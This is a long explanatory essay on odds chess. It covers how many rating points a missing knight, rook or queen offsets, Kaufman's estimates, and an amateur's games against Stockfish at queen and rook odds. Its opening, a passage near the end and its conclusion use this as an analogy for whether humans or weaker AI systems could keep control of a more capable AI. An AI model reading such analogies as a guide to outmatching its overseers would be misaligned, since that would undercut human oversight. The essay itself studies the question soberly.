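# Odds chess and how far extra resources can offset a more skilled opponent

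## Rating gaps, material handicaps and the break-even point

In odds chess, the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing. Masters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries gave such handicaps to tempt weaker opponents into playing for money. Each game also tested, on a small scale, how large an advantage in resources is needed to offset a given gap in skill. The same question arises in military theory, when a large force meets a smaller but better one, and in AI safety, where researchers ask whether people or weaker AI systems could keep control of a more capable AI if they started with enough advantages.

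Chess suits the question because skill is easy to measure and resources are easy to vary. Players have numerical ratings, backed by millions of recorded games, and removing a knight before the first move doesn't change the rules or the aim of the game. Armies and companies with more resources than their rivals usually differ from them in many other ways too. Before numerical ratings existed, chess players graded amateurs by the handicap they needed. A "rook player" needed an extra rook to compete with a master.

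### The Elo scale

The modern scale is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation and that FIDE, the international federation, adopted in 1970. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, puts average strength at 1500, expert strength above 2000 and world-class players at 2500 or more. Predictions depend only on the rating gap, the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. From the gap one gets the expected score, which is the average number of points per game with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. For the weaker player the formula is

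expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

and the stronger player expects the rest of the point. With no gap the power of ten equals 1 and each side expects half. Every additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten.

A player rated 200 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%. At a gap of 400 points, the expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. A gap of 2,449 points is roughly that between a club amateur and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The amateur's expected score is then 1/(1 + 10^6.12), or about 1 in 1.3 million, which is equivalent to one win or two draws in 1.3 million games.

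The first two figures cover matchups that occur at tournaments every weekend. FIDE's official table (2023), which uses a slightly different curve, gives 24% and 8% for the same two cases. Nobody has measured the third figure. In *The Elo rating system*, the statistician Sonas (2011) examined 1.54 million games, nearly all those FIDE used for its ratings between October 2007 and August 2010, and found only 53 with a gap of exactly 700 points. By grouping the games into wider bands, he could follow the curve to about 900 points, where the stronger player scored 98 to 100%. A prediction for a gap of 2,449 points extends the curve more than 1,500 points past that.

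The formula fits imperfectly even where there are plenty of games. Favourites in Sonas's data scored about 76% at a gap of 240, where the formula predicts 80%, and about 70% at a gap of 180, where it predicts 73%. He found that the formula matched the results well once he shrank every gap to five sixths of its size. A reader commented under the article that FIDE's own rules might have inflated some of the gaps. FIDE counted any gap above 400 as 400, so strong players who kept beating very weak ones gained points they had not really earned. Shrinking the 2,449-point gap in the same way gives 2,041 and raises the weaker player's expected score to about 1 in 126,000, ten times the earlier figure. Sonas also saw some evidence that the favourite's score stops rising at around 99% once the gap passes 800. If that is right, the formula understates the underdog's chances at huge gaps by far more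 than a factor of ten.

FIDE's table rounds the weaker player's expected score to zero for any rating gap above 735 points. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a 2650 grandmaster playing a 1900 player. The grandmaster's expected score is exactly 100%, so he gains nothing for a win, loses 5 rating points for a draw and loses 10 for a defeat. For a gap of 2,449 points, the estimates of the weaker player's expected score are therefore zero, 1 in 1.3 million and 1 in 126,000, and there are no games to test which is right. The safe conclusion is that the weaker player practically always loses.

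### What a rating leaves out

An Elo rating is relative to a pool of players. A 2400 player facing a 2200 player has the same expected score as an 1800 player facing a 1600 player, and adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero (FIDE's regulations describe it as "arbitrary"), so a 2000 rating does not mean a player is twice as strong as someone rated 1000. Ratings from different pools are also not directly comparable. Chess websites, national federations and the lists that rank chess programs each have their own pool, so the stated gap between a person and a program often comes from subtracting ratings on different scales.

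A whole pool of players can also improve without its ratings moving, because equal gains leave every rating gap unchanged. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) studied 3.9 million classical (slow tournament) games from 2015 to 2023. In the autumn of 2020, much stronger analysis software became free to everyone. The share of drawn games rose from about 24% before Covid to 28% after it, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. Judged by how often they drew, players rated 2000 after the change resembled earlier players rated 2144. Ben-Moshe and Genesove take this as a sign that players across the rating range had improved together. They had no record of the moves or of who used the software, so they could only infer the cause.

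The Elo formula also doesn't separate draws from wins and losses. An expected score of 24% could mean 24 wins and 76 losses in a hundred games, or 48 draws and 52 losses. Stronger players draw more. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and consult chess programs, Glickman reports that about 95% of games between the top-rated players end in draws. In odds games, a 50% score against a stronger opponent may come from winning half the games or from drawing all of them, and the difference matters a great deal to someone who cares about never losing.

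A performance rating describes a player's results in a single match or tournament. It is the rating at which the player's expected score against those opponents would equal their actual score. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 against players rated 1800 has a performance rating of 1800 + 400 × log10(0.6/0.4), or about 1870. FIDE's table, which it uses instead of the formula, gives 1872. A perfect score has no finite performance rating, because the expected score is below 100% at every finite rating. FIDE uses a rating difference of 800 points in such cases and acknowledges that the true value is indeterminate.

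### What a missing piece is worth

Material odds are handicaps in which the stronger player, the odds giver, starts without one or more pieces, while the odds receiver has the full set. In "knight odds", the giver starts with only one knight. Comparing handicaps requires a value for each piece. Beginners' books give 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

The textbook piece values are misleading for odds games. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who has long worked on chess programs, argued in December 2025 that they are endgame values with little relevance to the starting position. He published new estimates in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela Chess Zero's account of an event where strong players faced a program that started without a rook or other pieces. (Leela Chess Zero is an open chess program built on a neural network.) His unit is the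 f-pawn, the pawn in front of the king's bishop. Odds givers traditionally remove that pawn because removing any other opens a line for their rook, bishop or queen, which gives them some compensation.

| Missing piece | Textbook value | Kaufman's value at the start of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 (f-pawn) |
| Knight | 3 | about 3 |
| Bishop | 3 | about 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | about 4, perhaps slightly more |
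| Queen | 9 | about 8 |

The rook's value changes most. It starts in a corner behind its own pawns and often does little until the middle of the game, whereas a knight can jump out on the first move. By the endgame, most of the pawns and pieces are gone, and the rook has open lines and is worth its full 5 points. On the textbook scale, a rook (5) is closer to two knights (6) than to one (3), but Kaufman explicitly puts rook odds closer to knight odds than to two-knight odds.

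These are round numbers from one expert, and the pawn's value is the least certain. In January 2024, Kaufman published a list that valued the knight at 2.81, the rook at 3.70 and the queen at 7.95, in proportions close to the later ones. But he valued White's f-pawn at only 0.71, which made a knight worth nearly four f-pawns instead of three. Playing without the f-pawn is also considerably worse for Black than for White, because White can use the first move to aim at the weakened king.

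### From a result to a rating value

Piece values rank handicaps by their worth in pawns, but they don't show how large a skill gap an extra knight offsets. Measuring that requires games between players of known strength, and two quantities describe the result.

The break-even point is the rating at which a player receiving a given handicap scores 50% against a given odds giver (usually a chess program) at a given time limit. The rating value of a handicap is the rating gap it cancels. If a 2000-rated player gives a knight and breaks even against 1500-rated players, the break-even point is 1500 and the knight is worth 500 rating points in that pairing.

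Few matches end in an exact tie, so one needs a way to get the value from any score. Suppose the handicap works as though it added V points to the receiver's rating. The effective gap is then the real gap minus V, and the receiver's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^((gap − V)/400)). Setting this equal to the score the receiver actually made and solving for V gives

rating value = gap + 400 × log10(score / (1 − score))

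Suppose a 2000-rated player gives a knight to a 1400-rated player in each of twenty games. The rating gap is 600 points, so without the handicap the weaker player would expect to score about 3%. If the weaker player instead scores 5 points out of 20, the logarithm term is 400 × log10(5/15), or about −191. Adding this to the gap values the knight at about 409 rating points, which is too little to make the match even. If the weaker player scores 10, the term is zero and the knight is worth the full 600 points. If the weaker player scores 15, the knight is worth about 791 points, which more than offsets the gap.

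The giver's performance rating leads to the same number. A score of 75% against a 1400 opponent is a performance rating of 1591, which is 409 points below the giver's actual rating of 2000. A player's performance rating at odds is therefore an estimate of the break-even point, provided that the handicap is worth about the same to a 1591 player as to the 1400 opponent.

If a knight is worth 409 rating points, it reduces a gap of 1,000 points to an effective gap of 591. Under the formula, this raises the receiver's expected score from 0.3% to about 3%, so the weaker player still loses nearly every game.

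The reliability of such a value depends first on the number of games. Over ten games without draws between evenly matched sides, chance typically shifts the estimate by about 110 rating points in either direction; over a hundred games, the shift falls to about 35. The estimate is less reliable when the score is lopsided. Going from half a point out of ten to one point, a difference of a single draw, changes it by 130 points. If the receiver loses every game, the logarithm has no finite value, and the result shows only that the handicap was worth much less than the rating gap. Putting FIDE's conventional 800 into the formula in that case would produce a number with no evidence behind it.

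Results near 50% are also better because the logarithm term is then close to zero, so it hardly depends on the exact shape of the Elo curve, which Sonas found to be somewhat off. The rating value still depends on the rating gap, which is less reliable when a program gives the odds, because a program's rating generally comes from games against other programs. Any error in that rating carries over into the rating value. The break-even point is more reliable in these games because it requires only the human receivers' ratings, all from one pool, and their score.

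The rating value of a knight depends on how strong the two players are and how much time they have, so a value from one pairing is a poor guide to a very different one.

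## Why an extra piece is worth more to a better player

In 2008 Kaufman estimated how many rating points a knight is worth at different levels of play. The blogger titotal quotes him at length in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. Kaufman put the knight at around 1,000 points when the player receiving it is near international-master level (about 2400, one title below grandmaster). He was rated about 2400 and had played many knight-odds games with students. He broke even with those rated about 1800, which makes the knight worth 600 points in that pairing. He thought an 1800 player could probably give a knight to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900. Among average eight-year-olds, he considered a knight a slight edge, "maybe 50 points or so".

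Kaufman gave no game counts, so these are a coach's impressions, but he has repeated the central one. In *Can Komodo give knight odds in standard chess to a master?*, he recalled successfully giving knight odds to players rated up to about 1800 on the American scale, which he equated with 1700 on FIDE's. When koedem (2019) asked a computer-chess forum about fair handicaps between people in *Human odds games*, Kaufman answered that someone who was even with him at knight odds was an 1800 player, someone even at rook odds was a 1600 player, and someone even at queen odds was a 1000 player.

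In the same discussion he offered a rule based on the average of the two players' ratings. At an average of 2000, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds a move, he valued a knight at 500 points. For other averages he suggested a quadratic adjustment:

rating value of a knight = 500 × (average rating / 2000)²

The table compares this rule with his estimates from 2008. The 3400 in the first row is simply 1,000 points above an international master.

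| Giver and receiver | Kaufman's 2008 estimate | His 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3400 and 2400 | about 1,000 | 1,051 |
| 2400 and 1800 | about 600 | 551 |
| 1800 and 1400 | about 400 | 320 |
| 1400 and 1100 | about 300 | 195 |
| 1100 and 900 | about 200 | 125 |

The two sets of figures agree well at high ratings but diverge at lower ones. The rule can't be a law of chess, because its values depend on the Elo scale's arbitrary zero point. In 2024 Kaufman published a third set, for ten-minute games and Chess.com ratings. In this set, an 1800 player has even chances when giving a knight to a 1493 player or receiving one from a 2242 player, so the knight is worth 307 points in the first pairing and 442 in the second. The values in all three sets rise steeply with the level of play, but any one of them could easily be wrong by a third.

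Chess programs extend the comparison to higher levels of skill. For *Some handicap results and conclusions*, Kaufman had Komodo, a program he helped write, play about 400 games against itself at each of several handicaps. Both sides were equally skilled, so the score directly gave each handicap's value in rating points. Removing White's f-pawn was equivalent to losing 390 points, compared with about 100 for people rated around 2000. A knight's value is harder to measure this way, because the side with the extra piece wins more than 99% of the games. Kaufman's estimates of its value for engines range from 1,250 to 1,460 points.

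### Grading players by the odds they needed

Masters used a graded system of handicaps long before ratings existed to test it. François-André Philidor, the leading player of the eighteenth century, played the vast majority of his games at odds. Howard Staunton, the strongest English player of the 1840s, devoted more than 300 pages of his 510-page 1849 manual to odds games. The American Paul Morphy, who dominated chess in the late 1850s, gave odds in about 15% of his known games.

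The smallest handicap was draw odds, where a draw counted as a win for the weaker player. Next came "pawn and move", in which the master played Black without the f-pawn, so the weaker player also moved first. In "pawn and two moves", the weaker player began with two moves in a row. The larger handicaps were a knight, a rook and a queen, with various combinations in between. Players disagreed about whether pawn and three moves was a useful step or too close to a knight. Teachers could also use the steps to track progress, since a student who kept winning moved down to a smaller handicap.

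Material odds grew rarer over the nineteenth century. The historian Macon Shibut gives three reasons. Chess clocks let players handicap the stronger player's time instead. The Soviet Union paid its masters and expected them to be cultural icons rather than hustlers. Analysts also came to judge positions by best play, so starting a game from a lost position seemed pointless.

Kaufman adds that the standard of play rose until it was no longer reasonable to give a strong player a whole piece. He estimates that a knight would make a rapid game fair between Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, and someone rated 2200. By that estimate, no human is strong enough to give a knight at that speed to anyone rated much above 2200. In 2001 Garry Kasparov gave two pawns a game in a match against Terence Chapman, a London businessman of about master strength, and won by only 2½ to 1½.

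Faster games allow larger handicaps because a receiver with less time makes more mistakes, and those mistakes determine how much an extra piece is worth. Kaufman's rule of thumb is that keeping the chances level in a three-minute game takes about twice the handicap needed in a slow one. According to Kaufman, Bobby Fischer sometimes gave knights to masters in blitz. Moran (1995) recalled watching the grandmaster Max Dlugy beat a 2150 player after giving both a knight and extra time on the clock.

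### A lead has to survive its holder's mistakes

To win, a player who starts with an extra knight still has to play 40 or more moves without giving back the advantage. Kaufman explained his scale by the rate of blunders: at lower levels of play, the player receiving the knight more often gives a piece or more straight back. In 1889, Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, made the related complaint that taking odds was bad training, because the receiver could make many mistakes that would each lose an even game. The handicap is in effect an allowance for mistakes, and a strong receiver uses it up more slowly than a beginner, who may do so in ten moves.

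A simple model shows how large the effect can be. All its numbers are assumptions, chosen for illustration. The receiver starts M pawns ahead and loses d pawns a move on average, after counting the giver's mistakes too. Single moves vary around that average by a random amount with standard deviation s. The receiver wins if still ahead after T moves, and the model has no draws. The probability of winning is then

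Φ((M − dT) / (s√T))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The numerator is the lead the receiver expects to have left at the end, and the denominator is the typical size of the accumulated luck.

If d = 0.05, s = 0.4 and T = 40, the receiver expects to lose 2 pawns over the game, with a typical swing of about 2.5 pawns either way. Without odds, the receiver wins 21% of the games, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 225 points. With a lead of 3 pawns, roughly a knight, the receiver expects to finish 1 pawn ahead and wins 65% of the games. By the formula for rating values, the knight is worth about 340 points.

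Now suppose both players are better, so that d and s are half as large. The two must shrink together because a given rating gap predicts the same score at every level, so the ratio of average loss to luck must stay the same. The score without odds therefore stays at 21%. But the receiver still starts with a 3-pawn lead, now expects to keep 2 pawns of it, with a typical swing of only about 1.3 pawns, and wins 94% of the games.

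| Assumed players | d | s | Moves | Score without odds | Score with 3 extra pawns | Value of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.05 | 0.4 | 40 | 21% | 65% | about 340 |
| Half the errors | 0.025 | 0.2 | 40 | 21% | 94% | about 710 |
| Four times the errors | 0.2 | 1.6 | 40 | 21% | 31% | about 90 |
| First case, longer game | 0.05 | 0.4 | 70 | 15% | 44% | about 260 |

The rating gap is the same in the first three rows, but the value of the lead varies eightfold. The third row resembles the games of Kaufman's eight-year-olds, in which players lose pieces so often that starting with an extra one hardly matters.

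In the last row, the game lasts 70 moves. The receiver expects to have lost 3.5 pawns by then, more than the whole lead, and the 65% falls to 44%. With these numbers the expected lead reaches zero at move 60. As long as the giver gains on average, a long enough game will wear down any lead, so the receiver should try to settle the game early and the giver should try to prolong it.

Real games are less regular than this model, because mistakes come unevenly and players who fall behind change their plans. Still, the model accounts for both the direction and the steepness of Kaufman's scale using only the fact that better players make smaller mistakes.

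### Trading down

A receiver can make fewer and less damaging mistakes by exchanging pieces. titotal gives the arithmetic for queen odds, using the textbook piece values. The receiver starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Even exchanges take the same amount from both sides, so once all the bishops and knights are gone, the count is 27 to 18. The lead is still 9 points, but it is now 50%, and the giver has only two rooks and some pawns left to set traps with.

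At knight odds the lead starts much smaller, at 39 to 36, or 8%. If the players exchange queens, rooks and the giver's three remaining bishops and knights, the receiver has a knight and eight pawns against eight pawns, and the lead becomes 11 to 8, or 38%. In the model, trading lowers d and s because there are fewer ways to go wrong.

A player rated 2100 by FIDE wrote in Kaufman's Komodo discussion that he could beat any engine fairly consistently at knight odds by playing simple openings and trading pieces. When the engine gave him two pawns instead, he lost nearly every game. He said this was because a win is much easier to find with a whole extra knight. Kaufman likewise found that people exploit extra material much better than a positional advantage of similar size, such as free moves at the start.

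The weaker player can't rely on trading pieces, though, because the stronger one can decline exchanges. When someone argued in an online discussion that every exchange increases the odds receiver's advantage, Moran called this far too simplistic. He replied that a very strong player who knew he would be giving a knight would look for openings in which exchanges are hard to get.

The receiver also has to choose exchanges carefully. If the players trade all the pawns as well as the pieces, the one with an extra knight is left with a king and knight against a bare king. The lead is then infinite as a percentage, but a lone knight can't force checkmate, so the game is a draw. The usual advice is to trade pieces and keep pawns. An exchange also doesn't help if it loses a pawn or lets an enemy piece into a strong position. Steinitz complained that odds receivers got into the habit of swapping pieces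 only to reduce the forces.

A smaller material lead is sometimes easier to use. koedem described playing Komodo at rook odds and usually losing, because the extra rook did little while the program outplayed him elsewhere on the board. He eventually thought of trading a rook for one of Komodo's bishops or knights. This reduced his lead from a rook to a minor piece, but he found it much easier to play. Kaufman replied that rook odds are still the larger handicap at every level, by about 7 to 5.

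Holding a lead is also a separate skill from playing well in general, as Kaufman showed in a test with Komodo. The program had just lost all three games at knight odds to a man named Gilden, who was nearly 75 and had a FIDE rating of 2114. Kaufman then had the same version give a knight to Fritz 11, an older program rated 2853 on an engine rating list, and Komodo won 13 to 7. If Komodo was about 3400, as Kaufman assumed elsewhere, the knight was worth only about 440 points to Fritz, far below the roughly 1,300 he estimated for when Komodo plays itself.

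Kaufman suspected that Fritz didn't know to simplify when ahead, though he doubted that this was the full explanation. In most of its wins, Komodo built up a strong attack on the king, which it never managed against Gilden. Three games and twenty games are small samples, and the games against Fritz were three times as fast. But *Stockfish Handicap Matches* (Kaufman, 2020) discusses a later test that supports this result. Stockfish 11 gave a knight to several engines rated below 2800 and scored 57.4% over 1,000 games. Kaufman's scale describes people, who learn to protect a lead as they improve, and we can't assume that every highly rated opponent has learned to do so.

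### Tests on recorded games

If the value of a lead depends on the holder's mistakes, two groups of players should get different results from the same advantage. Keren (2026) makes this comparison in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*. He had Stockfish play itself at a strength of 1500, and he collected games between people rated 1500 to 1520 on the chess website Lichess. He measured White's advantage as an expected score, calibrated on the results of engine games. For both groups, he found positions where White had a given advantage and recorded how White actually did.

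| White's advantage (expected score) | Engines from move 15 | People from move 15 | Engines from move 30 | People from move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

People scored lower than engines in every row, by about 0.08 on average, and the gap was largest for big advantages late in the game. With an advantage of 0.75 at move 30, engines scored 81% and people 64%. Between equal opponents, that lead was worth about 250 rating points to the engines and 100 to the people, or two and a half times as much to the engines. To account for this difference, the drift model, with d set to zero because the opponents are equal, would need nearly two and a half times as much random variation in the people's games as in the engines'.

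Keren attributes the difference to calculation errors and time pressure, the mechanism discussed here. But a 1500 setting in Stockfish and a 1500 rating on Lichess are on different scales, so the people may just have been weaker than the engine. That would still fit Kaufman's idea, but the comparison can't confirm his numbers. Confirming them would require the same table for people rated 1000, 1500, 2000 and 2500.

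His main experiment shows where the drift model is too smooth. He let a full-strength engine choose one move for White in games between the 1500-strength engines. White's average score was 0.512 when the move came at a random moment, almost the same as with no help, but 0.705 when an algorithm picked a good moment. Much of the result at this level therefore depends on a few critical moves, and a receiver who avoids one or two large blunders may keep a lead despite many small inaccuracies.

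*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates as equal to within a tenth of a pawn. These positions occurred 16.1 million times in one month of Lichess games. After adjusting for the players' ratings, Park found that some positions consistently favoured White and others Black. When Park split the accounts into two groups, the skew in one group predicted the skew in the other with a slope of 0.69. The pattern also appeared in games from eight months later.

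Players on the disfavoured side also took longer to move than players on the favoured side, 67% longer in the most lopsided positions. That suggests the positions are harder to play from one side, even though an engine rates the two sides as equal. An engine evaluation of "three pawns ahead" could likewise overstate or understate what a person can do with the lead.

However, the effect is small. The typical skew was about 2 percentage points, or about 12 rating points between equal players, and only 4 of the 1,661 positions had a skew above 10 percentage points in both groups. Park also cautions that his data can't separate the effect of a position from that of the people who choose it, since those who often play a line may know it unusually well. His result is good evidence that difficulty matters separately from the engine's evaluation, but it can't explain why a knight is worth 600 points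 in one pairing and 200 in another.

### Beginners and perfect players

Extra material does almost nothing for the weakest players. As a child, titotal lost many games to his father, a strong tournament player, even though his father gave him queen odds, because he left pieces where they could be taken. In koedem's discussion, the programmer Uri Blass described children he could beat with a knight, a bishop and his pawns against a full set. He needed only the pawns against the weakest children, who didn't capture them and let one reach the far side of the board and become a queen.

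A bigger handicap doesn't help players who don't notice when a piece is under attack, because they will lose two extra rooks much as they lose one. They first have to learn to see simple threats and to deliver checkmate with the material they have. After that, each improvement in their play makes an extra knight worth more to them.

At the other end, a receiver who makes no mistakes can't be outplayed. A chess position has a fixed outcome under best play, so if it is a win for the receiver, this player will win against anyone, however strong. Kaufman noted that for a strong enough receiver the rating value of a knight may be infinite, since even perfect play by the giver would not be enough. In practice nobody plays that well for a whole game, though the people who beat Leela Chess Zero at rook odds in Jerusalem came close, with accuracy scores of at least 97%. Rating-based models of a weaker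 AI overseeing a stronger one also flatten at both ends, where further gains in general capability no longer change the result.

Between perfect players, the value of a handicap would no longer rise gradually. Most experts believe chess is a draw from the normal starting position, so a small handicap might not change the result, while a slightly larger one might decide the game. Kaufman thinks that starting with two moves in a row gives White an advantage but not a forced win, and that starting with three would be winning.

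## An amateur against Stockfish with pieces missing

In 2023 titotal tested how large a handicap an ordinary player needs against Stockfish by playing it himself. His Lichess ratings were 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid (a slower form of the game), which an online calculator converted to about 1100 on FIDE's scale. He played Stockfish 14, which had an estimated rating of 3549. The Elo formula gives the weaker player about one chance in 1.3 million when the gap is 2,449 points. titotal suspected that his real chance was even lower, about that of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

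He removed the pieces in Lichess's board editor and played against the site's strongest computer setting, level 8. There, Stockfish searches to a depth of 22, counting each side's moves separately, and takes one second per move. He doesn't mention a time limit for himself, and unlimited thinking time would make it easier to hold a lead.

### The games

He started with queen odds, won the first three games and finished with nine wins and one loss, in which he blundered his own queen. He planned to keep every piece protected, watch for simple threats and trade pieces whenever he could. Stockfish still trapped some of his pieces and won pawns, but it needed its own pieces to trap his, and he had usually traded most of them off before it could win back a queen's worth of material.

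When Stockfish started without its two bishops, the amateur lost, won, lost and won again. He found these games harder because a small early error often led to bigger problems. At rook odds, he lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, then played roughly 30 more before his first win. He played only a few games at knight odds and lost them all, though he noted that a grandmaster had won 80% of his games against Komodo at the same odds.

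The rook result looks odd next to the two-bishop result. By the textbook values, two bishops are worth 6 points and a rook 5, so the two handicaps should be about equally difficult. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though he played only four bishop games. If he had been equally likely to win with either handicap, at least two of his three wins would fall among those four games only about 1% of the time.

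titotal blamed the rook's slow start. Until it left its corner, he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material. Stockfish used that time to attack weak points and shut his pieces in, and when the rook finally came into play, most of the lead had gone. Kaufman's values for the starting position fit this account, since two bishops at 3.5 each add up to 7, which is close to a queen and well above a rook.

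One of the lost games shows how the rest of a lead can disappear. The amateur had a rook against a knight and an extra pawn, an advantage worth 3 points in all. He saw that moving the rook one square up or down would allow a knight fork, an attack on his king and rook at once, so he moved it elsewhere. Stockfish checked with the knight, forcing the king to move, and then forked king and rook with a bishop. Another plausible move would have left the rook shut in behind enemy pieces. Only one retreat kept the advantage. In the game he eventually won, the opening allowed him to trade most of the pieces, and he reached an ending in which each side had a knight and he had two extra pawns.

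### Converting the scores into ratings

titotal gave each result an "equivalent ELO". This is his performance rating, worked out as if Stockfish had had all its pieces:

equivalent rating = 3549 + 400 × log10(score / (1 − score))

The table compares his figures with the formula. Its last column estimates Stockfish's break-even point from the same scores, assuming his rating really was 1100.

| Stockfish starts without | Result | titotal's equivalent rating | Recalculated | Break-even point |
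|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins, 1 loss | about 3,900 | about 3,930 | about 720 |
| Two bishops | 2 wins, 2 losses | about 3,549 | 3,549 | 1,100 |
| Rook | 1 win, 1 draw, about 48 losses | about 2,750 | about 2,870 at 2%; about 2,945 at 3% | about 1,700 at 3% |
| Knight | a few games, all lost | none | none | none |

The first two figures are correct, but the rook figure contains an error. He put his success rate at 2%, which corresponds to a rating of about 2,870, whereas 2,750 corresponds to 1%. The 2% also leaves out the draw. One win and one draw from about 50 games make 1.5 points, or 3%, which corresponds to a rating of about 2,945.

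These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty from so few games. Nine wins in ten games at queen odds are compatible with a true winning rate from about 55% to above 99%, so the equivalent rating could be anywhere from 3,590 to 4,590. For the bishops the range is about 3,090 to 4,000. The two ranges overlap, and these games don't show that a queen is the larger handicap. The rook figure is based on the number of games it took to win once, which varies a lot by chance. A player with a true 2% chance of winning each game would have about a one in ten chance of winning within the first five games, and about the same chance of having no wins after 114.

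He also estimated that the rook had improved his odds of winning by at least four orders of magnitude, the bishops by six and the queen by seven. The arithmetic is right if "odds" means the ratio of wins to losses, but it starts from the untested figure of 1 in 1.3 million. Sonas's correction to the Elo curve lowers each estimate by one order of magnitude.

His own rating is uncertain too. A regression on 5,727 players in *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, a post on a computer-chess forum, converts a Lichess blitz rating of 1200 to about 1180, with a typical error of 159 points. One commenter on the experiment used another converter and got results from about 830 to 1210, depending on which of the two Lichess ratings he entered and which FIDE list he chose. An error in the amateur's rating would move every break-even point by the same amount, but it wouldn't affect the equivalent ratings,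 which depend only on Stockfish's rating and the score. Stockfish's rating is uncertain as well, because 3549 is an estimate of its general strength and nobody measured it for one-second moves against people on Lichess.

Kaufman put his own break-even points at 1,000 for queen odds and 1,600 for rook odds, while Stockfish's are about 720 and 1,700. By these estimates, Stockfish did about as well as a strong human master when giving rook odds and worse when giving queen odds, although its rating is more than 1,100 points above Kaufman's. Both sets of figures are rough, but even an error of 300 points would leave Stockfish far short of what its rating suggests.

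### The conclusion and the trouble with it

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position against a far more capable AI to an amateur's against a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight hardly mattered, since the amateur can't expect to win. By the same reasoning, titotal replied, Stockfish should have beaten him without its queen, and it didn't. He concluded that for any level of skill there is some resource advantage too large to overcome, and that its holder has to understand the game well enough to use it.

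In chess, the first part is true but doesn't need an experiment. He said himself that he could obviously beat a program that had only its king. The games showed that the threshold for this player lay somewhere between a rook and a queen, much lower than some people expected. Most of the objections are about whether the threshold would have been the same against another opponent of the same strength.

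### Positions Stockfish had not trained for

Most of the debate took place in the comments on titotal's post on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers who work on AI risk. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued there that Stockfish was playing a kind of game it wasn't designed for. The program judges positions partly with a small neural network, and its developers decide which changes to keep by running huge numbers of test games. If those test games don't start with a queen missing, he wrote, neither the network nor the rest of the program is tuned for such a start. The human receiving the odds doesn't have this problem, because a player with a full set can play much as usual.

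Another commenter doubted that the positions were so unfamiliar, since most positions in a queen-odds game could also arise in ordinary chess, if rarely. A program that learns by playing itself may have met similar ones early in training, when it still made terrible moves, and any program's search has to evaluate bad positions to reject them. Branwen replied that Stockfish would never lose its queen so early in a normal game, and that later training would long since have erased any lessons from its worst early games. He pointed to DeepMind's work with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, in which researchers retrained the chess program AlphaZero from scratch for each variant of the rules, even when the change was as small as a ban on castling in the first ten moves.

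When Stockfish is a queen down, every move leads to a lost position, so its choice depends on small differences between very bad evaluations. If those differences are mostly noise, extra calculation won't help much. According to a post in the computer-chess forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, most evaluation functions are not designed for positions a queen down, and their evaluations there are often worthless. One commenter on the experiment gave the example of a position where White can't lose as long as he keeps moving his king, but Stockfish 14 rated Black as 15 pawns ahead. titotal had also tried queen odds on Lichess's analysis board, with a deeper search and more time for Stockfish, and still won easily. That is some evidence that a lack of calculation wasn't the main problem.

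### Playing as if the opponent were perfect

A second commenter, lc, thought the problem was worse than unfamiliar positions. Stockfish chooses the move that does best against the best reply. It has no model of its opponent, so it makes no adjustment for one rated 1200. This works extremely well between equal opponents. But when Stockfish is a queen down, it has no winning chances against best play, and playing this way throws away most of the chances it would get from a weaker opponent's mistakes.

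Suppose Stockfish has to choose between two moves (the numbers here are invented). The first is solid and leaves it 8 pawns behind. The second sets a trap that leaves it 10 pawns behind if the opponent finds the right reply, and level if not. Against an amateur who misses such traps 40% of the time, the second move is better, because the average deficit is 6 pawns and Stockfish has a real chance of saving the game. But Stockfish assumes the opponent will find the right reply, so it plays the solid move. Over a whole game, choices like this give the amateur simple positions and even exchanges, which help the player with extra material.

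Another player noticed the same behaviour when practising endings. In a lost position, Stockfish's king often runs far away to postpone checkmate for as many moves as possible. The king then can't help with the defence, which makes the win very easy for a person who would otherwise have little idea how to proceed.

Strong human players do the opposite when they give odds. Commenters pointed out that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best at fast chess, had reached 2500 on Chess.com while deliberately giving up his queen in every game, and that the grandmaster Aman Hambleton had reached 2100 in a similar way. They avoided trades, kept the position complicated and took advantage of their opponents' shortage of time. These were not true queen odds, since Hambleton usually got a pawn for the queen and dislodged the enemy king, and fast games favour the player giving odds. But their opponents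 were far stronger than an 1100 amateur. titotal had also suspected that a grandmaster might give odds better than Stockfish, because a person can pick traps that a particular opponent is likely to miss.

Evidence from Go suggests that an engine needs more than familiarity with handicap positions to give odds well. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. The main developer of KataGo, a leading Go program, wrote that its training included such games, as well as games in which one side could search up to eight times as much as the other. KataGo had therefore learned to prefer positions where a shallower search makes mistakes. Although KataGo is stronger in normal play, he believed that top amateurs and professionals still did better than it when giving more than six stones to much weaker players. He thought it played too "honestly" and lacked knowledge of what weaker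 people find hard, but he had no hard data for this.

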